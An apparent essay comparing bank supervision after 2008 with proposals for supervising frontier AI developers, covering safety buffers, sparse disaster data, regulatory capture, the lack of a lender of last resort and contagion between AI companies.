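Most of the repairs to banking after 2008 relied on capital to absorb losses. An AI developer can set money aside to compensate people it harms, but money cannot recover a stolen model or undo an epidemic. The "buffers" in Mehta's scheme are extra tests and restrictions, which make an accident less likely but do not absorb the damage if one happens. Regulators can help banks in a crisis by releasing a capital buffer, but relaxing the tests on AI models during an emergency would help nobody.

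Regulators also have very few AI disasters to learn from. Banks could at least estimate defaults from millions of past loans, even if they used data from the wrong years. If each frontier model release had a 5.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of 50 releases without one. Newer models can also do more than older ones, so the early releases are weak evidence about the next.

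The small number of frontier developers makes supervision easier in some ways, because officials could know each company well and compare them all on the same subject. But if a dozen developers paid for their own supervisor, each would provide about 8% of the supervisor's budget on average, and the largest probably much more. Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of its supervisor's budget, which gave the supervisor good reason to avoid upsetting the bank. Governments may also hesitate to restrict a developer they see as essential to competing with other countries.

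British bank supervisors say they do not try to prevent every failure. That approach is sensible for most AI faults, such as a model that misreads invoices or stops working for a day, but much less so for irreversible harm. In 2008, central banks could lend to banks that were running out of cash. Mehta points out that no institution could do anything comparable if a dangerous AI system spread out of control. For the worst risks, AI supervisors would therefore have to intervene on weaker evidence than a bank supervisor would need, and would sometimes stop models that were safe.

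Mehta also regrets that AI has no market in which lenders charge a developer more as it becomes riskier. That absence may matter less than it seems, because lenders charged AIG and Bear Stearns too little until shortly before the two firms failed.

Trouble can also spread between AI companies that owe each other nothing. An attack may work on two models because their developers used similar methods, and a developer may train its model on another model's mistakes. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse similarly spread to banks that merely resembled it. But bank supervisors could use data on every bank's uninsured deposits and bond losses to list those most likely to be next. An AI regulator would struggle to make such a list because companies rarely have to disclose which model their products run on.
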